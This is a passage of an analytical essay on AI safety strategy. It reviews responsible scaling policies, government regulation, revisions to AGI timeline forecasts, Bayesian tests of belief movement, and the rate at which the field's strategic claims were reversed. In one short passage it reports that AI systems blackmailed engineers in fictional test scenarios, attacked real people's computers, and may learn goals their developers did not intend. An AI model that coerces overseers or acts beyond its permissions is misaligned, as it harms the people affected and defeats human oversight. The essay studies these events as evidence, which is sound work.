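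Anthropic (2026) also assessed the policy's results. It credited the policy with making the company build better safeguards. To meet the standard for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic developed classifiers, models that check what users ask and what the main model answers, and block dangerous material. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

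The thresholds have not produced agreement about when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A company can't easily persuade its rivals to stop when it isn't sure that its own model has crossed a threshold.

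Outside observers judge responsible scaling policies less favorably. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the claimed successes but adds that Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. *Have we already lost?*, whose author helped write the original proposal for these policies, says that voluntary commitments by single companies now seem unlikely to hold. Most other companies' policies were weaker from the start. Many never mentioned withdrawing a model, and xAI had plausibly already violated its own policy.

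Dai's premise that companies delay releases over problems such as bioweapons had some support at Anthropic, which made safeguards against biological weapons a condition of launching its more capable models. That requirement doesn't show that Anthropic actually delayed a release, and it has become weaker evidence for the premise since Anthropic stopped promising to hold back regardless of what its competitors do.

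The announcement of November 2026 was the most serious test so far. Under Anthropic's policy, the AI research threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly comes from automating research. The company then plans to take measures that include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and a risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert, but not an unconditional pause. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety report was about a single model and the announcement was about the company's expected progress.

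Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's investor prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down unilaterally. On his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but regards other limits as useful only if the whole industry adopts them. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

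Responsible scaling policies fit "holds but smaller" as a way to improve safeguards, but so far they have not bought any time. No pause appears in Anthropic's log, and the company gave up the unconditional promise before its models reached the abilities for which it would have mattered most. Nobody knows how companies would have behaved without these policies. They might have released the same models with weaker protection. Or lawmakers might have acted sooner if there had been no voluntary scheme, in which case the policies would have done some harm.

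### Pessimism about governments

People found voluntary commitments appealing partly because they expected little from governments. According to *Have we already lost?*, the 2024 plan assumed that halting AI development in the near future was infeasible. At most, people hoped for enough political will to support conditional pauses once the danger was obvious.

Much of what followed supports the pessimists. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that government action on AI safety had been slow, that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had so far had little influence at the federal level in the United States. *Have we already lost?* says that the current American administration explicitly opposes "AI Safety", has revoked several earlier measures, and has made international cooperation less likely by antagonising allies.

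Anthropic also observed that government action was not "happening organically" as AI became more capable. In the overhang argument, Christiano valued later time so highly partly because he expected governments to respond to what AI can do. If they respond less than he expected, v is lower, and the effect of speeding up AI looks worse than his central guess of zero.

Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code for AI developers impose duties on the most advanced companies, though mostly to assess risks and publish plans. Politicians have also been easier to persuade than many people assumed. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) reports that his campaign group, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence.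 Some people had advised the group to talk about current issues instead.

Up to three-quarters of the lawmakers briefed supported the campaign, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians will not listen. But those who agreed to a briefing may have been more sympathetic than their colleagues, and supporting a campaign is much easier than passing a law that an industry opposes.

US bills proposing stronger measures have not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) describes one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the technology. Anthropic has circulated a much milder draft. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web,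 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text.

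Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. That is a serious obstacle, because Anthropic's experience with biology shows how a vague threshold can undermine an agreement. Still, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise because its rivals might not stop, and an agreement that rivals could verify would remove that reason.

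The proposal is a few days old, and no company has made a binding commitment. It is evidence that the leaders of the largest companies will now discuss limits in public, which few people in AI safety were counting on in 2024. It doesn't show that they would keep to those limits, and the history of responsible scaling policies is a reason to doubt it.

The belief that governments would do little is scored "holds but smaller", because lawmakers have acted but no government has imposed a limit on how capable AI may become. The belief that a halt is infeasible is harder to score, because people who hold it tend not to campaign for a halt, which makes one less likely. No halt has happened, but that is weak evidence about what would have happened if the field had spent its money and talent on asking for one in 2023.

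Such a campaign might also have failed and used up goodwill. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Ngo quotes, argues that a pause will do far more good later, when more is at stake, and that an early one may waste the opportunity. Ngo distrusts this reasoning. Like the overhang argument, it is a case for accepting more risk now in exchange for a later benefit, and nobody can yet check whether that benefit will arrive.

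## Forecasts of AI timelines that moved and moved back

Changes in AGI timeline forecasts are easier to track than changes in plans for the whole field. Forecasters publish their forecasts with dates and often with probabilities, so anyone can see how far each one moved and what reason the forecaster gave. Strategy also depends on these forecasts. Dai's argument about lost time matters more if AGI is two years away than if it is twenty, and few people would start a six-year research project if they expected AGI in three.

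Between April 2025 and November 2026, the best-known forecasters of AGI moved their dates two to four years later, then moved them earlier again. Nobody knows yet which date was closest, so these revisions are not reversals. But they show how well-informed people change their minds, and how much of the change comes from events.

### Decades sooner

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report known in AI safety as "biological anchors". She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using biological quantities as guides, such as the computing a human brain does over a lifetime. She then projected when a developer could afford that much. She gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050 and roughly a 15% chance by 2036. Two years later, she gave it a 50% chance by about 2040 and about a 35% chance by 2036.

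The forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland moved even further. Both now work at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, whose *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their past medians. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median was about 2070, a rough inference from a probability he gave for 2040. By the end of 2022 it was 2027.

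In 2021, Lifland's median was 2060. He was discounting early dates because he reasonably worried that people who join AI safety tend to already expect AGI soon. He then moved his median earlier five times, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. One reason was that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

### Later, then sooner again

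In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own programming and research and reach superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. The median can fall after the most likely year because a forecast of this kind has a long tail of late dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case and said Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028.

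The forecasts that followed concern three events. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so useful for research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

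| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: gaps between benchmark scores and real work. Lifland: the group's first model |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a discussion of progress in 2025. Lifland: corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
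| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished new model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, from late 2029 | Mid-2030, from early 2032 | Faster progress on long programming tasks |
| August 2026 | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods using programmers' speed and company revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | An estimate that AI is already speeding up research |

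Newspapers reported the longer timelines as a retreat. The AI Futures Project objects that several of them compared the scenario's most likely year with later medians, which made the change look bigger than it was.

Kokotajlo's move in August 2025 followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) used METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. That length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically. Progress was therefore around 50% faster than usual, but Greenblatt took this as a reason to expect AGI later, having seen good arguments for much faster progress.

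The trend then continued at the faster rate. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites results from newly tested models and says the medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only a slight further shortening. They were somewhat more confident because three ways of forecasting an automated coder gave similar dates.

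Less than three months later, they were very surprised by METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. They now put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

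Much depends on that one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and at 1.3 AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues also checked several simple extrapolations, which pointed to dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Some of these relied on Anthropic's data too, so they are not independent confirmation.

### Mistakes in the model and news about the world

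A forecast can change because of unexpected events or because the forecaster finds a mistake. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lets us separate the two. With Lifland's median settings, the model behind the 2025 scenario predicted a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than an automated coder) in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031.

About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate programming. The old model's builders hadn't noticed that it assumed software improvements never get harder to find. It also contained a bug that exaggerated the help from early AI systems. Another year came from including the computing that experiments need, and another from projecting slower growth in computing and staff. The last year came from revised settings, including 0.6 years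 because measured progress was slower than expected. Most of the delay therefore came from correcting the calculation rather than from new evidence.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI's time horizon had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published. But they had drawn that curve incorrectly, and the growth was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their old model. A reader using the published curve would have thought progress was a third slower than forecast when it was on schedule. Across all their numerical predictions, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

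In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028, because he suspected the model had undiscovered faults. In August 2026, he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

The AI Futures Project's new model is also fragile. Changing just one of its 33 parameters, the one that controls whether growth in time horizons speeds up, could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses only 8 parameters.

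### Programmers who were slower with AI

Lifland's "downlift" of July 2025 presumably refers to a trial METR published that month. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval about 2% to 39%).

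METR's later experiment, reported in February 2026, found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. The 1.2 figure came from developers who had been in the original trial. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, METR thinks both figures are too low, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that sometimes took it away.

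The later result does not show that the first trial was wrong, because the tools had improved a great deal in between and the developers had more practice with them. Testing whether the first trial misjudged the tools of early 2025 would require repeating it with those tools. It would be a mistake to treat its finding as lasting evidence that AI does not help good programmers, since results like this can go out of date, as the medical advice on daily aspirin did.

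The trial's other finding, that developers misjudged their own speed, may hold up longer. It matters to the forecasts because Lifland and colleagues base them partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff report how much AI speeds them up. In April 2026 the typical answer was that AI made them 4 times as fast. Kokotajlo assumed 2 times, because staff probably overestimate the speedup.

In his simplest forecast, the gain above 1 doubles every five months until AI makes programmers 20 times as fast, at which point he expects an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.6 months, a rate the surveys could support, the date becomes November 2027.

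### Movement and uncertainty

A rational forecaster cannot expect her probability to move in a known direction. If she gives AGI before 2030 a 40% chance but expects, on average, to say 60% next year, she already has reason to say 60% today. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is called the martingale property, and it follows from Bayes' rule.

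Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this property into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

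Suppose a forecaster's probability is 0.5, and a piece of news will move it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Her movement, measured as the squared change, will be 0.3² = 0.09 either way. Her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), will fall from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of 0.09 as well.

In general, if her probability is p now and q after the news, the average of q is p, so the average of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty is p − p² minus the average of q − q². Here p and the average of q cancel, which also leaves the average of q² minus p².

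A forecaster who goes from 0.2 to 0.7, then to 0.3, then to 0.8 has a total movement of 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.66. Her uncertainty is 0.16 at both the start and the end, so it has not fallen. If many forecasters behave like this, they are probably overreacting to new evidence. Too little movement suggests that forecasters are clinging to old views.

A single path can't show that a forecaster is irrational, because the equality holds only on average. A rational forecaster at 0.2 can reach 0.7 at most 2 times in 7, because otherwise her later probabilities would average more than 0.2. By the same reasoning, she can then fall to 0.3 at most 3 times in 7, and climb to 0.8 at most 3 times in 8. Multiplying these limits gives a maximum chance of just under 5% for the whole path. A few rational forecasters in a hundred might therefore follow it, and those are the ones people would notice.

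Adding more forecasters improves the evidence less than it seems to, because they all observe the same events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI progress over 18 months was faster than most groups had expected. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting geopolitics) were among the furthest off, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. When most forecasters err in the same direction, they may share a bias, or a single surprise may have affected them all.

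Whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate AI progress also depends on the period and the measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey whose respondents expected AI to score 88% on a programming benchmark by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%, but the respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that forecasters as a group overshot but should not change their views much as a result. By early 2026, progress was exceeding forecasts. Planned Obsolescence, a blog Cotra co-founded, revisited its January forecasts for AI programming after about a month and found them "much too conservative".

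### From median dates to one fixed event

The test applies to the probability of one fixed event, not to median dates, which can move in ways the forecaster could have predicted. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each month if it has not already arrived, with a median five years away. If a year passes without AGI, her median is still five years away, so the date has moved a year later although her view of the technology has not changed. Her probability that AGI arrives by the original median date has fallen from 50% to 43%, but this fall is balanced by the 13% chance she had given to AGI arriving during the year, which would have raised that probability to 100%.

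The same simple assumption converts Kokotajlo's medians into rough probabilities of AGI before 2030. The last row uses 50%, the midpoint of his group's probability range for AGI before 2028.

| Forecast made | Median for AGI | Implied chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Mid-2028 | 64% |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 50% |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 43% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 56% |
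| November 2026 | End of 2027 | 85% |

His movement is 0.13 and his uncertainty falls by 0.10. Using either end of the group's range as the last forecast keeps the two figures within 0.05 of each other. He therefore moved about as much as a rational person would on average, given how much more certain he became, even though he seemed to retreat and then jump forward.

These figures are rough, because a different assumption about the shape of the forecast would change all of them and counting more of his statements would add movement. The forecasts also don't all predict quite the same event. Those since August assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the earlier ones were unclear about government intervention and other deliberate delays. Excluding such delays makes the predicted date earlier even without new evidence.

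### Updating all the way at once

The martingale property is the basis for the popular advice that anyone who can predict how her beliefs will change should change them now. Joe Carlsmith applies this advice to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He argues that people often accept in the abstract that AI will become very powerful, but feel the danger only once they see the systems. If they can foresee being more worried then, and would think the worry justified, they should be more worried already. For example, if someone sees a 50% chance that AI will soon be so capable that she would put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, her estimate today must be at least 10%.

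Critics of the advice point out that the property restricts only the average change. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving this year should expect that number to fall slightly in most months, because most months will pass without AGI. The small chance of a large rise balances these likely falls. So a long drift in one direction does not by itself show that a forecaster is irrational.

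Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020) that forecasters in a geopolitical tournament who made frequent, small revisions were more accurate than those who made large ones. Small revisions can still be full updates if most news is minor, or if the new estimate is noisy and so justifies moving only part of the way toward it.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would revisit his forecast within about three months and expected to move toward "somewhat shorter timelines", partly because of private information. He also said that caution had pushed him toward later dates. In April he moved his forecast earlier. His December expectation was consistent with his forecast at the time if he also saw a smaller chance of a larger move toward later dates. Otherwise he should have shortened his timelines in December.

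The researcher reading Dai's post can check herself in the same way. If she expects to be 40% confident in his argument after another week's thought, she should be near 40% now, unless she also thinks she may find a serious flaw in that time. If she has a one-in-four chance of finding a flaw that would lower her confidence to 4%, she should be 31% confident today.

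## Whether the record yields a rate for AI safety

Eight of the strategic claims that have guided AI safety now have enough of a record to label. All eight are disputed or delivered less than people hoped. That is largely why people still write about them, so a fair count must also include claims that held up.

### Claims that held

The clearest of these is that advanced AI could arrive within decades, so people should start preparing early. Most experts once thought this view was eccentric. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met there thought it was odd that the company's own mission was to build AGI. *AI 2027* says AGI may well arrive before 2028.

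Another claim that held is that engineers could build AGI from existing methods, so safety researchers could do useful work on those methods immediately. According to *What just happened?*, Christiano was arguing against people who thought nobody could do meaningful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Progress has since come mostly from enlarging and refining existing methods, and researchers have found ways to train the resulting models to misbehave less.

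People in AI safety also warned that an AI might learn goals other than the ones its developers trained it to pursue, so developers would have to look for such goals. Ngo thinks this idea was so important that it is now hard to appreciate how new it was. AI systems have since blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios and attacked real people's computers. "Goals" may not be the right word for what drives this behaviour, but developers did need to look for it.

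In all three cases, events have confirmed the premise more directly than the benefit of acting on it. Companies might have done much of the same safety work anyway, because customers want reliable products. The label "holds" therefore slightly overstates the evidence.

### The tally

| Strategic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI could arrive within decades, so prepare early | Holds |
| AGI can come from existing methods, so do safety work on those | Holds |
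| AI may learn unintended goals, so look for them | Holds |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks will make AI safer | Holds but smaller |
| Voluntary commitments by companies will improve safeguards | Holds but smaller |
| Governments will do little, so plan without them | Holds but smaller |
| Speeding up AI now buys time later | Comes to nothing |
| A theory of agents should come before engineering | Comes to nothing |
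| Specifying human values is a central obstacle | Contested |
| People will get only one try at alignment | Contested |
| Careful people should work inside AI companies | Contested |

The label for theory-first research applies only to the plan. The table leaves out the premise that nobody can safely build superhuman AI without such a theory, because its record is too thin. It leaves out three other claims for the same reason: that alignment training carries over to new situations, that better agents slow later progress, and that a halt is infeasible.

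Two of the eight settled claims were reversed, a rate of 25%. The rate would be 45% (5 in 11) if all three contested claims turned out to be reversals, and 18% (2 in 11) if none did.

None of the settled claims is a sign flip. The rule applied earlier to Bostrom's deliberation ladder adds one to the number of sign flips and two to the number of claims, which gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10. That may be too low, because sign flips are hard to establish. The most likely sign flip in the table, working inside AI companies, is still contested for that reason.

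Eight claims are a very small sample. Even if the sample were random, 2 reversals would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

### Which claims people remember

The eleven claims in the table are not a random sample of the strategic claims AI safety researchers have made. Most were included because people still argue about them, and the first three because they held. The table omits claims that failed without much notice and claims that everyone now takes for granted.

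An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone remembers 10 past claims, of which 6 were reversed and 4 held, and suppose she is three times as likely to remember a reversed claim as one that held. Dividing the 6 reversals by three corrects for this and leaves 2 reversals for every 4 claims that held. The corrected reversal rate is 2 in 6, or 33%, compared with 60% among the claims she remembers.

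Dividing the table's 2 reversals by the same invented factor of three gives 0.67. The 6 surviving claims are not adjusted, so the corrected rate is 0.67/6.67, or 10%.

People can also remember successes more readily than reversals. A field that wins recruits and funding by pointing to its good predictions will repeat those predictions often. If reversed claims were half as likely to be remembered as other claims, the table's 2 reversals would represent 4, and the rate would rise to 40%. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger in AI safety.

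Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about theories. Scientific realists hold that a theory's success is good evidence that it is at least roughly true. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) replied with twelve theories that succeeded in their day although their central ideas corresponded to nothing real. They include the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the caloric theory of heat and the optical aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. The aether theory led to the surprising and correct prediction that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a disc's shadow.

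Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory that still looks sound, one could find six that do not, a failure rate of about 86%. The inference that today's successful theories will probably fail too is called the pessimistic induction. People in AI safety sometimes reason the same way, concluding from a few famous strategic mistakes that current plans are probably mistaken too.

Mizrahi objects in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* that Laudan chose his examples to make a point. Mizrahi instead searched two science dictionaries and a reference book on the history of science for theories and the things they posit, found 1,046 entries, and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accept 32 of these, have abandoned 3, and are debating 5. Without the debated entries, the failure rate is 3 in 35, or about 9%.

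This sample probably errs in the other direction. Dictionaries of chemistry and physics mostly explain ideas that students need now, so they favour ideas that have survived. Many of these ideas are also recent and have had little time to fail. Mizrahi cites an estimate that half of all scientific work dates from the last 15 to 20 years. The history of science therefore yields a failure rate of 86% or 9%, depending on who collects the examples and how. A list of AI safety claims could easily be as misleading.

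### Shrinking the rate itself

A rate based on a few claims is a noisy estimate, so it should also be shrunk toward a prior. One simple way is to treat the prior as a number of imaginary past claims and add them to the real ones. For example, a prior worth ten claims with a 30% reversal rate adds 3 reversals in 10 claims. In the invented example, 6 of 10 remembered claims reversed, so the combined rate is 9 of 20, or 45%.

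Someone who also corrects for memory should do that before applying the prior. Dividing the 6 reversals by the memory factor of three leaves 2, and the result is (3 + 2)/(10 + 6), or 31%. The table below repeats both adjustments with the counts for AI safety, but the prior and the memory factor are still invented.

| Count | Raw rate | Corrected for memory | Shrunk | Corrected, then shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
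| Invented example: 6 of 10 | 60% | 33% | 45% | 31% |
| Settled AI safety claims: 2 of 8 | 25% | 10% | 28% | 22% |
| All contested claims count as reversals: 5 of 11 | 45% | 22% | 38% | 26% |
| No contested claims count as reversals: 2 of 11 | 18% | 7% | 24% | 19% |

Most of the stability in the last column comes from the prior, which counts as ten imaginary claims against eight real ones. The rates for medicine reported earlier ranged from 9% to 54%. Replacing the 30% prior with the lowest or highest of these changes the fully adjusted rate for the settled claims from 22% to 9% or 36%. The choice of prior therefore affects the result more than anything in the AI safety record does.

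### Choosing a reference class

A prior has to come from some class of past cases, and any claim belongs to many classes. "Training models to refuse bioweapons requests makes the world safer" can be classed as an established practice, a recommendation based on expert opinion, a prediction about what attackers and companies will do, or a claim by people whose jobs depend on it. These classes may have different failure rates, and the claim itself doesn't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

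Some saw the reference class problem as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects other accounts, including versions of the view that probability is a degree of belief. He proposes treating every probability as relative to a condition. On this view, a strategic claim has one probability of being reversed given that it rests on expert opinion and another given that it concerns how companies will behave, but no single probability independent of such conditions. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which probability a person should act on.

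One way to choose a reference class is to ask which one works most like AI strategy. Three features seem especially relevant: how soon and how clearly people find out they were wrong, whether the cases are independent of one another, and what depends on the answer.

| Class | Feedback | Independence | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of medical practices | Clear, but often years late | Fairly high: different treatments and patients | Patients' health, one practice at a time |
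| Replications in social science | Clear, if somebody repeats the study | High: random choice of papers across many fields | Usually low |
| Expert guidelines | Weak: committees can keep untested advice | Lower: one committee makes many recommendations | Patients' health, across a whole specialty |
| Expert political forecasts | Clear, by a fixed date | Low when many forecasts concern one event | Mostly the forecaster's reputation |
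| AI safety strategy | Weak: nobody can see how the alternative would have gone | Low: few people, shared assumptions, one history | Possibly everyone, and perhaps irreversible |

Weak feedback makes a recorded reversal rate too low. If nobody can run the trial that would have exposed a bad plan, the plan remains accepted, like a guideline recommendation that no one has tested. Some of the AI safety claims labelled "holds" or "holds but smaller" may have those labels because feedback was too weak to show that they were wrong.

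The rate is less certain because the claims are not fully independent. Several depend on the rapid success of language models. If that progress had stalled in 2020, the advice to prepare early would look premature, research on existing methods might look like a dead end, and there might still be time to develop a theory of agents before powerful AI arrives. One event would have changed several labels, so the eight settled claims provide less evidence than eight separate medical trials.

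The stakes can affect how people argue for a claim, though they don't directly make it true or false. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that the future could go so many ways that people can easily find one in which their research matters. Money, prestige or a strong wish to have an impact can lead them to concentrate on that scenario. A forecaster who has to name a winner before an election has much less room to choose a scenario that suits them.

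Political forecasts have the best feedback, but the superforecasters' errors about recent AI progress showed that a good record in politics does not necessarily carry over to AI. The best sampling is in repl
ications, which test whether an effect recurs under similar conditions, whereas a strategic claim concerns a single course of events.

The closest match to a strategic claim in AI safety is probably a guideline recommendation based on expert opinion. It tells people what to do, it lacks a decisive test, and a small group of specialists writes it. Committees dropped or weakened about 26% of such recommendations in American heart guidelines by the next edition. This is close to the invented prior of 30%, but it measures something different, because some of the dropped advice may have been correct. People planning for superintelligence also can't yet check their advice against outcomes,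 as heart specialists can by following their patients.

### Past theories and present ones

Even a complete and accurate record of past claims would not automatically give the failure rate of new ones. Magnus and Callender (2004) make this point about the pessimistic induction in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*. Building on work by Colin Howson and Peter Lewis, they argue that both sides of the realism debate commit the base rate fallacy, which means ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case.

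The realists make the same kind of mistake as a doctor who trusts a positive test without asking how rare the disease is. Even if success is a good test for truth, a successful theory is probably false if true theories are rare enough.

Laudan's side makes the opposite mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists proposed 1,000 theories in the past, of which 10 were true. All 10 succeeded, and so did 60 of the 990 false ones. Then 60 of the 70 successful theories were false, which is Laudan's 6 in 7. Now suppose that half of 1,000 present theories are true, and that true and false theories succeed at the same rates as before. About 530 theories succeed, and only 30 of these, or 6%, are false. The failure rate is lower only because a larger share of the proposed theories are true.

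Magnus and Callender compare the pessimistic induction to pouring half the balls from one urn into a second and drawing only from the second. The draws are evidence about the first urn only if both have the same mix. Similarly, the failure rate of AI safety claims from 2010 applies to claims made in 2026 only if the share of good claims has stayed about the same.

The reversal rate may have risen or fallen over time. Newer claims may hold up better because researchers can now test some of their premises on real models, whereas early writers had no relevant systems to study. But they may hold up worse if, as Ngo argues, the field gave up much of its early clarity as it grew and sought prestige.

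The rate also depends on how claims are counted. Magnus and Callender doubt that there is any neutral way to count past theories, and ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. The AI safety tally has the same problem. People used the overhang argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, and counting these as three claims would raise the settled rate from 2 in 8 to 4 in 10. The wording of a claim can also change the rate. Voluntary commitments "hold but smaller" as a way to improve safeguards, but they have so far failed as a way to buy time, and scoring them on that would make the rate 3 in 8.

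*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) argues that people generally commit the fallacy only when they have access to the relevant base rate, and that nobody has access to the share of theories that are true. By that standard, a researcher who ignores the reversal rate in AI safety commits no fallacy, because nobody knows that rate. But she still needs a prior, and ignoring past cases would not make it more reliable.

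Magnus and Callender recommend "retail" arguments, which are about particular things, over wholesale arguments about science in general. Physicists accepted atoms because of specific theories and experiments, including Jean Perrin's in 1908, not because most theories about atoms turn out to be true. Retail arguments can still use base rates if someone can measure those rates independently. Physicists looking for the W particle, for example, needed to know how often other events would imitate it, and they could predict this from theories they had tested separately. AI strategy has few such rates, although someone could count how often companies delay releases over safety problems.

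### The claim that AI is different

Some people would reject all of these reference classes because no earlier technology resembles a machine more intelligent than people. *But AI is different*, a 2026 essay, criticizes this objection. It calls the premise that AI is different philosophical, because people derive it from a concept of intelligence and not from observed systems. Whenever past cases suggest that a risk is overstated, defenders of the premise can imagine a future AI so powerful that the comparison no longer applies.

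The essay identifies three ways of doing this: defenders can place superintelligence outside every reference class, assume that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, or specify the future system so loosely that it differs from past cases in whatever way the argument requires. Evidence from present-day AI can then never count against the premise. The essay attributes the spread in risk estimates to this, with some people at 1% and others at 50% although they know the same facts. It adds that scholars still disagree about how much the internet contributed to the economy, despite having full records, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

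This is a good objection to using "AI is different" to dismiss every comparison, but it does not show that AI is like earlier technologies. Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but that is weak evidence about whether AI will, because AI has a much clearer way to do it. Some evidence could also weaken the premise. If AI had stopped improving in 2020, fewer people would believe it now.

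A related complaint is that AI safety researchers have repeatedly raised false alarms, so people should stop listening. Scott Alexander answers it in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with the example of a doctor whose patient wants to take an untested drug. The doctor warns against 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time the patient takes the dose and is fine. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Any drug becomes toxic at some dose, and a careful doctor will give a warning before the patient reaches it.

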